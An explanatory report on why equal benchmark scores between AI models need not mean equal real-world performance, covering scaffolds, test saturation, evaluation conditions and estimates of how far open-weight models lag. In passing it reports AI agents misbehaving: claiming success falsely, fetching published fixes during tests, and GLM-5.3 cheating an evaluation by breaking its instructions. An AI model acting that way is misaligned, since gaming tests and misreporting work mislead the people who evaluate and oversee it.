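# Why matching a model on benchmarks may not mean matching it in real-world use

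## Models, benchmarks and the systems built around them

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence compare models largely by their scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and usually conclude that a newer model has caught up when it matches an established one's score. It may well have caught up on the test, but a company that switches to it may not get the same work done, because the company also relies on software, data, records and habits that developed around the old model. How important these are, and how long a newcomer needs to obtain them, matters for commercial forecasts and for safety decisions that treat a dangerous capability as already available elsewhere.

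### One model, two jobs

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input into an output. For a language model, both are mostly text. Suppose an examiner asks a language model a multiple-choice question: which of four lines of code will stop a website from admitting a user who leaves the password box empty? The model produces a letter, and a grading program compares it with the answer key. On its own, the model can do nothing more. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, says that a model "answers one prompt and stops". It also keeps no memory from one call to the next.

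Suppose a company's website has this fault, and the company wants the same model to repair it. The model cannot open the company's files, so another program, called a scaffold or harness, does that for it. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of tools, such as reading a file, editing one or running the tests. The model requests the login code by replying in a fixed format. The scaffold fetches the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The next reply may be an edit, which the scaffold applies before running the tests and sending any errors back to the model. The loop continues until the model produces a final message or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent.

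Finished products add still more components around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications.

Grading the repair is harder than grading the letter. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test for almost exactly this login fault. Its checks submit one login with an empty password and another with no password, scan the new code for errors, and look in the site's security log for a blocked attempt. The agent's own report of success doesn't count, because, in the guide's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

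Some benchmarks consist of questions with an answer key. Others, like the widely used SWE-bench Verified, consist of real faults from public software projects, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. A model needs a scaffold to take the second kind of test, so the score reflects both. According to figures collected in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own. Because a score is hard to interpret without its conditions, "measured capability" has to mean what a model achieves on a defined set of tasks under stated conditions.

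### Benchmark parity and operational parity

Two models have benchmark parity when they score the same, within error, on the same tests. That error can be large. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites earlier work in which ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified spread by as much as 6 points. It also calculates that, with 45 tasks, a comparison of two scaffolds will detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time. The same problem affects comparisons of two models, so a short test that finds no difference does not establish parity. Establishing parity requires showing that the difference is smaller than a stated bound, and few benchmark designers do this. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

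Operational parity is a stricter condition, which two models meet when they achieve the same results on real work, each in the system and with the users it would have in practice. For the login fault, this means that both models close the security hole without locking out legitimate customers, that the company's engineers accept either model's change, and that the work takes about the same amount of money and attention.

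Two systems can match on one of those results and differ on another, so anyone claiming operational parity has to say which result they mean. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, while the amount of text the agents processed per solved task (a fair proxy for cost) differed 40-fold across the study. Agents with the same success rate can also differ in consistency. An agent that always solves the same three quarters of its tasks and an agent that has a 75% chance of solving any task on each attempt will both score 75% on average. But the chance of solving a randomly chosen task three times in a row is 75% for the first agent and about 42% for the second.

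### Four ingredients that sit outside the model

Four things could keep two models with equal scores from doing equally well at work.

- **Tool integration** is the connection, through the scaffold, between the model and the programs, data and permissions that a job needs. To repair the login page an agent needs the company's code, a machine on which to run it, and permission to propose a change.
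- **Operational telemetry** is what a running system records automatically: logs, alerts, errors, outcomes. The web server writes down every login attempt whether or not anybody is interested.
- **A user feedback loop** starts with people's reactions to a deployed model, such as an engineer's rejection of its change, and exists only if somebody uses those reactions to improve the next version.
- **Deployment experience** is what developers, organisations and users have learned about making a model work. It lives in people's heads, and in routines and checklists.

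A single mishap can involve all of them. Say the agent had no access to a realistic set of customer accounts, and its repair locks out everyone whose password contains an accented letter. The server's count of failed logins jumps, which is telemetry. Customers complain and an engineer reverses the change. If the model's developer later trains on that reversal, that is a feedback loop. The company's experience then leads to a rule that no agent may change the login code without testing the change on twenty varied accounts.

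These categories overlap. Software may log the engineer's reversal automatically, as it would telemetry, but the reversal is feedback because it records a person's judgement of the model's work. Companies can also turn experience into something they can store. Anthropic advises teams to build test cases from their bug trackers and support queues, and reports that teams with such tests can move to a new model in days, while others face weeks.

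An ingredient can hold the follower back only if the follower's side lacks it, so it also matters who has each one. The company that runs the website owns the server's logs and keeps them when it changes models. Records of how millions of users reacted to a chatbot belong to the chatbot's developer.

### Two different ways for equal scores to mislead

Sometimes the score misstates the model's own ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a social science term, "construct", for a capability, meaning a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. A test gives indirect evidence of it, and that evidence may be poor. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. They give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers were chosen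 to make the arithmetic easy, so a good score is weak evidence of ability at harder arithmetic. Liu and Han found a cruder problem in early trials where their agents had web access. In 71% of those with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent simply fetched the published fix. They discarded those runs.

In other cases, the two models are equally capable, as their scores suggest, but one is less useful in practice because it lacks the tools or experienced users it needs. For example, its scaffold may not be able to read the server log, or the engineers using it may not yet have learned which of its changes to distrust.

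Benchmarks that overstate a model's ability and a weak product around a good model look alike from outside. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The term covers both explanations. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, contrasts the "incredible benchmarks" of Google's Gemini 3 with its near-absence from the places where people were using agents. The benchmarks could have overstated the model's ability, or Google could equally have had a good model and a weaker product around it, and it is impossible to tell which from this observation alone. The distinction matters because a better test would expose a weakness in the model, but fixing a missing connection to the server log takes engineering.

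### The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting a delay between the two kinds of parity runs as follows.

1. The leader's model and the follower's model have equal measured capability.
2. Results in real use also depend on other inputs.
3. The leader and the follower differ in those inputs.
4. The follower cannot acquire them quickly.

So a follower matches the leader on benchmarks before matching it in real-world use. If real work needs every input, the follower catches up there only when it obtains the last one. It catches up sooner if strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

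Each premise can fail while the others hold. Equal measured capability is the premise people most often take for granted, because published estimates of how far models trail the leaders are based on benchmark scores. For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Noise can hide a real difference, and so can a comparison in which each developer used its own preferred scaffold. If the scores match but misrepresent ability, the premise is true but doesn't support the argument, because the shortfall in real-world use then comes from the model itself.

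The dependence on other inputs surely varies by job. A benchmark closely resembles a job that consists of answering self-contained questions. Lambert expects the newer commercial uses, in accounting, law and healthcare, to depend much more on connections to existing software and on private data. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the prediction that better models would need less help from the systems around them, and tested it with five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. The prediction failed. Once runs spoiled by a software defect were excluded, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

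The leading model and a follower may also be used within the same surrounding system. Liu and Han ran models from several developers through the same three scaffolds, including Anthropic's Claude Code, which connects to other companies' models through a compatibility layer. A customer with its own scaffold, logs and trained staff can use them with either model.

Followers may close the remaining gap quickly. Lambert describes a market in which the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments (simulated tasks on which a model can practise) and followers buy them later at a steep discount. If followers can get what they lack within a fortnight, it is still true that matching on benchmarks doesn't mean matching in real-world use, but the difference hardly matters. When a job is easy enough, a cheaper model can even do it perfectly well before catching up on the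 benchmarks.

### The comparison that would settle it

What people ordinarily see is the leader's model in the leader's system against the follower's model in the follower's system. Both things change at once, so the difference has no clear owner. The cure is to cross them: put each model in each system, and try all four combinations on the same real tasks. Write *a* for the success rate of the leader's model in the leader's system, *b* for the follower's model in the leader's system, *c* for the leader's model in the follower's system, and *d* for the follower's model in its own. The visible gap then splits into two parts:

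*a* − *d* = (*a* − *b*) + (*b* − *d*)

The term *a* − *b* is the drop in performance when the follower's model replaces the leader's inside the leader's system, and *b* − *d* is the drop when the follower's model moves from that system to its own. If *a* and *b* are about equal, *c* and *d* are about equal, and *a* and *b* are well above *c* and *d*, then the surrounding systems explain the gap and the four-premise argument looks right. If *a* exceeds *b* and *c* exceeds *d* by a similar amount, the models differ and the benchmark didn't detect the difference. The effect of changing the model may also depend on the system. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means that no single figure for "the model's share" exists.

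These success rates from Liu and Han give a small example. They cover two models in two publicly available scaffolds on 445 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the DeepSeek figures are averages of two runs.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 79.3% | 81.8% | 2.5 points |
| OpenCode | 70.1% | 83.6% | 13.5 points |

Someone who tested DeepSeek and Qwen only in mini-SWE-agent would report that they were nearly equal, since DeepSeek's own two runs there differed by 1.8 points. A company that used OpenCode would find DeepSeek plainly better. This seems to be because Qwen's replies sometimes hit a length limit and OpenCode does not ask the model to continue.

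One striking pair is weak evidence. Across all seven of their models, Liu and Han found no scaffold consistently ahead. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which crossed three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks, attributes 2.7% of the variation in success to the model, 0.3% to the scaffold, and far more to the choice of task. Zhang and colleagues had argued that scaffolds often matter more than models when the models are close in ability. They said that a crossed experiment with the opposite result would count against them, and this one does for the tasks it tested. Yet *When Agents Fail* (2026), another crossed study, found that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of models within a benchmark.

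These are all benchmark tasks. For companies' own work, researchers have mostly filled in only parts of the table. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and scaffold on private company code. The top entry, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, resolved 38.8% of the tasks, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much was due to the model and how much to the scaffold. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes an experiment at the company Funnel, which ran two models in one system and randomly assigned each new request to Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight GLM-5.2. GLM answered each call more than twice as fast but took 14% longer per task, because it averaged 19 tool calls to Opus's 11. In the worst case, it kept repeating a database query whose results the tool cut off at 20 rows. Some of Funnel's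 stored instructions also named database tables that did not exist. Opus mostly worked around such faults. GLM now runs well at Funnel, but the company did not test both models again once the system suited GLM, which would have filled all four cells of the table.

Testing every combination of ingredients is much harder than swapping scaffolds. With two models and each ingredient either present or absent, there are 32 combinations. Some products accept only their own developer's models, which can rule out some of these combinations. Researchers also can't quickly give randomly chosen engineers a year of experience with a model, and engineers who have already spent a year with the leader's model bring habits they formed with it when they use the follower's.

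## What equal benchmark scores do and do not show

Different testers estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, was two, five or eight months behind the best American models. Each estimate is the time between when a leading model first did as well and when V4 Pro came out. The estimates differ because the testers used different tests under different conditions. Each tester could have said that V4 Pro had reached parity with an earlier model, but they would have named different models.

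The two-month figure comes from DeepSeek's own results, which put V4 Pro about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, gives an outside estimate of 2.2 months, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score. The five-month figure is for short hacking tasks and comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The eight-month figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

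CAISI ran V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out tests, whose questions developers should not have been able to train on. One was a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI calls semi-private because a few outside parties may have seen them. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. CAISI then borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

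*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. Fitting this formula to the results of 35 models put them all on one scale, where V4 Pro landed near GPT-5, a model eight months older. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro got 800 and the strongest American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, got 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

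### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. The percentages below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares several American models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
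| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (held-out programming) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

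GLM-5.2 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 in the first two rows. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, and the two models' scores differ by less than half a problem. On PortBench, Opus leads by 19 points, about three times the standard error of the difference. The mathematics test has too few hard problems for a stronger model to score much higher. This kind of saturation would also hide a follower's lead, but followers are usually behind, so it usually makes them look better than they are.

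Something similar happened with two American models in the spring of 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its skill at hacking, and sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5, which went on general release, matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about fifteen such benchmarks. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated two of the established ones, Cybench and CyberGym, so they could not show much of a gap. On newer, harder tests of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack, Mythos Preview was well ahead, as the ExploitBench row shows. Epoch's combined index put it about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some of the sceptics had also relied on results for an early version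 of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger.

A test can saturate well below 100%. Epoch found that about 5% of CyberGym's tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, and it suspects the practical ceiling is below 95%. In August Z.ai reported a CyberGym score of 84.5% for its next model, GLM-5.3, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But GLM-5.3 scored below both models on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The CyberGym score alone would have suggested that GLM-5.3 had overtaken them.

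### Training for the test

Developers can raise a score without a matching rise in ability. The simplest way is to train on the test questions, which often happens by accident because copies of public benchmarks circulate on the web. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, which it had assembled, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. CAISI was still using the benchmark in July.

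A laboratory can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark's questions without training on the questions themselves. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that developers can easily build practice environments that closely mimic a public benchmark. They found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, may outscore Fable 5 on their composite of tests. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it and largely, they say, because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

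Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Models sometimes break the rules, too. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in an evaluation by the security company Irregular.

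These practices make a follower look better than it is only if they help the follower more than they help the leader. Lambert presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he also thinks it would be naive to attribute their standing entirely to overfitting, and he calls their models strong.

Held-out tests are the usual check for whether a model was trained for the public ones. V4 Pro scored 74% to Opus 4.6's 79% on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 44% to 60% on PortBench and 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, which are held out. One would expect wider gaps on the held-out tests if DeepSeek had trained for the public ones, but they aren't proof. PortBench is a harder programming test than SWE-bench Verified, and CAISI allowed twice as much text for it, so a model that was merely weaker at big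 programming jobs would also fall further behind on it. V4 Pro also trailed Opus by an estimated 14 points on a public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. To isolate the effect of training for the test, CAISI would need held-out questions of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

Some developers rejected CAISI's result. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular Hacker News thread that called the evaluation a "hit piece" and attacked its choice of held-out benchmarks, while the model's supporters posted examples of what they considered frontier-level work on advanced academic problems. The critics have a point, because outsiders could not inspect PortBench, whose full description CAISI had yet to publish, and CAISI is an American agency grading a Chinese competitor. CAISI also gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, one of nine benchmarks, counted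 as much as the three mathematics tests combined, on which V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. That answers the charge that it picked tests V4 Pro would fail, but outsiders still can't check the tests.

### Conditions that hold a follower back

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models on those tests. AISI made no such special effort for open-weight models and says its setup probably underestimates them slightly. The choice of scaffold can also change scores.

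Testers also limit how many tokens (pieces of words) a model may process. A limit disadvantages a model that takes more steps to do the same work, as GLM-5.2 did compared with Opus 4.8 at the company Funnel. The same number of tokens also costs far more with some models than with others. AISI calculates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. More tokens don't always help, though. When AISI raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, each open-weight model still matched the same older models.

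How a model is hosted can also affect its scores. The developer of a closed model runs it for everyone, but whoever tests an open-weight model has to set it up or hire a company to do so. A wrong setting can make the model worse without an obvious sign, and so can storing its parameters at too low a precision to save memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers in a compressed 8-bit form because Z.ai itself seems to serve that form to users. It then checked its setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. This would catch a serious fault, but it is a weaker check on faults that appear only after hours of tool use, since both tests consist of short questions.

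Poor elicitation, tight token limits and faulty hosting all make an open-weight follower look worse than it is. CAISI's comparison also favours the leaders because it tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to see the most they could do. This is fair as a measure of capability, but it overstates what a leading model will do for ordinary customers, who get a version that blocks some requests.

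Some errors therefore favour the follower and others favour the leader. Their sizes vary with the test and the model, so they may not cancel out.

### What a lag in months measures

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leading models depend on how it treats uncertainty in benchmark scores. In October 2025, it put the best open-weight models three months behind on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. By May 2026, it put the average at four months. For each day of the year so far, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To test significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index. If the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as caught up.

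This rule favors the follower. When Epoch instead required the follower's best estimate to be strictly higher than the leader's, the lag grew from four months to six. Epoch also thinks its method may understate the true gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and because the leading laboratories don't always release their most capable models. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release by OpenAI.

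The measured lag also depends on the date chosen. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on the day Moonshot published its weights. The figure of 93 days for 3 December adds the 29 days that had passed since then. A model's lag is smallest at release, while Epoch's daily average also includes the days until the next model's release.

Two other recent estimates use narrower evidence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the longest tasks that models complete half the time, with length measured in human working time. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind, which implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies Epoch's approach to hacking tests alone.

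| Estimate | Date | Follower | Lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | best open-weight models | 3 months | many benchmarks |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | five fields, two held-out tests |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | best open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 by the strict rule | many benchmarks |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | four fields, one held-out test |
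| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | hacking only |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | best open-weight models | 4.4 months | task length |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | hacking only |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 a month later | one composite index |

The rows measure different things, so the column is not reliable evidence of a trend. Even CAISI's two figures come from different sets of tests, since its list of benchmarks for GLM-5.2 includes no test of abstract reasoning. In June, Dborin (2026) showed in *Prediction* how such a trend can mislead. Dborin drew a line through the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. The same calculation for 18 separate benchmarks gave an average lag that had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count of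 the lag on a related index was 93 days.

Lambert objects to expressing the gap between models as one number. He estimates that the tasks that matter to the industry change every 12 to 18 months and that benchmarks change with them, so a composite index doesn't measure quite the same ability from year to year. A single number also hides where a trailing model is weak. Lambert finds open-weight models far behind on a few unusual tests, including ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. The gap between leading models also varies by test. Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 by 16 points on ExploitBench but scores about the same as or slightly below it on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

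The clearest example is Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a July ranking of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It scored 32% on ExploitBench and, in 41 tasks, never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. These results were preliminary and came from few tests, but the gap was too wide for noise to explain.

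The claim that two models can both do a task is even weaker than the claim that they score equally. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, says that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. That may well be true even if one model succeeds much more often than the other.

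### Why the gap can widen on longer jobs

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that require a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

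The second is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. To take it over, an attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On this network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking even when it was new.

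So the gap grew as the task lengthened, but AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, though its other networks gave broadly the same result. The measurement is also coarse. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are neighbouring releases, so the difference between four months and seven is a single step in one developer's line of models. AISI adds that a model may have stalled either because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The network also had no defenders, so none of these results shows how a model would fare against a company that was watching for attacks.

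Kimi K3's results on the same network fit the pattern: it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it evidently had the skills for every step, but the most capable models completed it in six or seven of ten.

Small differences in reliability can produce large ones of this sort. Suppose that one model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and another 98%. If a single error ruins the job, and each error is independent of the others, the first model completes a 50-step job with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. For the second the figure is 0.98^50, about 36%. Now give both models a test of 500 single steps. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

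√(0.99 × 0.01 / 500 + 0.98 × 0.02 / 500) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

and the true difference is 1 point. Such a test would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Finding it four times in five would take roughly 2,300 questions, several times as many as most of the benchmarks above contain.

Real errors aren't independent. A model that always fails at one kind of step will fail every job that includes such a step, and will do better than the formula predicts on other jobs. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which lowers the chance of finishing.

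A model's ability to fix its own errors affects these results even more. If the 98% model notices and fixes half its errors, it does exactly as well as a 99% model that fixes none. If both models fix nine errors in ten, they complete about 90% and 95% of the jobs, and the gap between them shrinks from 24 points to 5. A test of single questions gives a model little chance to notice and fix a mistake, so two models with the same score may differ a good deal in how well they do this.

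Hacking tests suggest that a model can do well on self-contained tasks and still fail at open-ended work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 had strong results on self-contained tasks and was the first open-weight model with a verified success in Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, but had no success in open-ended research on real targets. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage of the scenarios but never finished one. Irregular concludes that open-weight models are now held back less by gaps in security knowledge than by difficulty in reliably keeping a long operation coherent and adapting when something fails.

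Unreliability matters even in a single-step job if the job is repeated thousands of times. Suppose two models each read 97% of a company's invoices correctly, but one makes errors only on handwritten invoices and the other makes them at random. Staff using the first model can process the handwritten invoices themselves and leave the rest to it, while staff using the second would have to check every invoice to catch the same number of errors.

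## Tool integration: how much the surrounding software changes results

A model can correct only the mistakes it can detect, and its scaffold controls what information it receives. Researchers have run the same model in different scaffolds, and some report differences of more than 30 points while others report almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from which scaffolds they compared and what they measured.

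### How a scaffold can lose the task

When the agent repairs the login page, everything the model reads at one step (the context) must fit in its context window, the most text it can take in at once. Search results and test logs soon fill a small window, and the simplest scaffolds then end the run even if the repair is unfinished.

In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared a simple rule for trimming the text in a model's context window with a gentler one. Under the gentler rule, once the text filled half the window, the scaffold (the software around the model) cut the middle out of long older tool results but kept the newest four whole. It also issued a warning when the model kept repeating a failed command. With a 20,480-token window, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks under the simple rule and 72 under the gentler one. With a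 262,144-token window, it did about equally well under both.

A scaffold can also discard something the model needs. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official scaffold, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low score to this and to the scaffold dropping the oldest text from long conversations. It reports that scores tripled when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old text instead.

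A poor set of tools can lead a model to the wrong part of the codebase. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, describes a bug in how the program Ansible handles passwords. Most agents searched for matching text and stopped at the top-level functions, but the fix belonged in a low-level utility. Auggie, a coding agent sold by Joobandi's employer Augment Code, found the utility using an index of the whole codebase. More tools aren't always better, though. Zhang and colleagues cite Vercel, whose agent went from 80% to 100% on its tasks when the company cut its tools from 15 to 2. Strong models can also work around a missing tool. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command line from Claude Code, Opus 5's result on 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task.

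The scaffold then has to run the tool, and problems on the machine may interfere. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project, tests many models in several scaffolds and publishes the logs. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search the logs from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Some obstacles appear only during grading. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds and the grader used different versions of Node, the program that runs JavaScript. In 13 trials, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version and the grader then crashed.

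Tool calls fail often, so a lot depends on what the model reads afterwards. On two of the three benchmarks, almost every run included a failed call, even when the agent solved the task. Runs in which the agent fixed such an error or a missed instruction were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and runs in which it checked its work, for example by writing a test, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are correlations, and some tasks may be easier both to check and to solve. But a model has much less information for fixing an error when the software returns only "failed" instead of the full error message.

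Finally, the scaffold or the model has to decide whether to continue. OpenCode did not continue replies that hit the length limit, which ended 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's trials on the larger set of tasks, and 33 of those failed. Vats and Golev found that scaffolds also fail in different ways. In 100 runs, OpenHands submitted a plausible but wrong solution 14 times, while Goose and OpenCode never did. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, and OpenCode ran out of time more often than OpenHands. This matters for the login page because an engineer can step in when an agent gives up but may not notice a repair that leaves the hole open.

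All these agents had the files they needed or a way to look for them. A company's agent may not have permission to read the server log or a connection to the customer database, and even a perfect loop won't help with that. Researchers have studied this kind of tool integration much less, because a benchmark has to supply everything a task requires.

### Studies that found large differences

Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks. On three benchmarks, they compared a specialist scaffold, written for that kind of task, with a generalist one that used the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. They later discarded one specialist because it contained benchmark examples. The specialist won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce a paper's results from its code, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.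 The generalist was usually cheaper.

Some of the gaps between scaffolds are very large. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 6% on the small SWE-bench in the generalist scaffold and 54% in a specialist one. On CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.3% in the generalist scaffold, at a cost of $127, and 42.2% in the specialist one, at $169, according to HAL's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The same model scored 77.8% with Claude Code, for $87, according to HAL's page for *Claude Code*. The HAL team then corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved on its page for *CORE-Bench Hard*.

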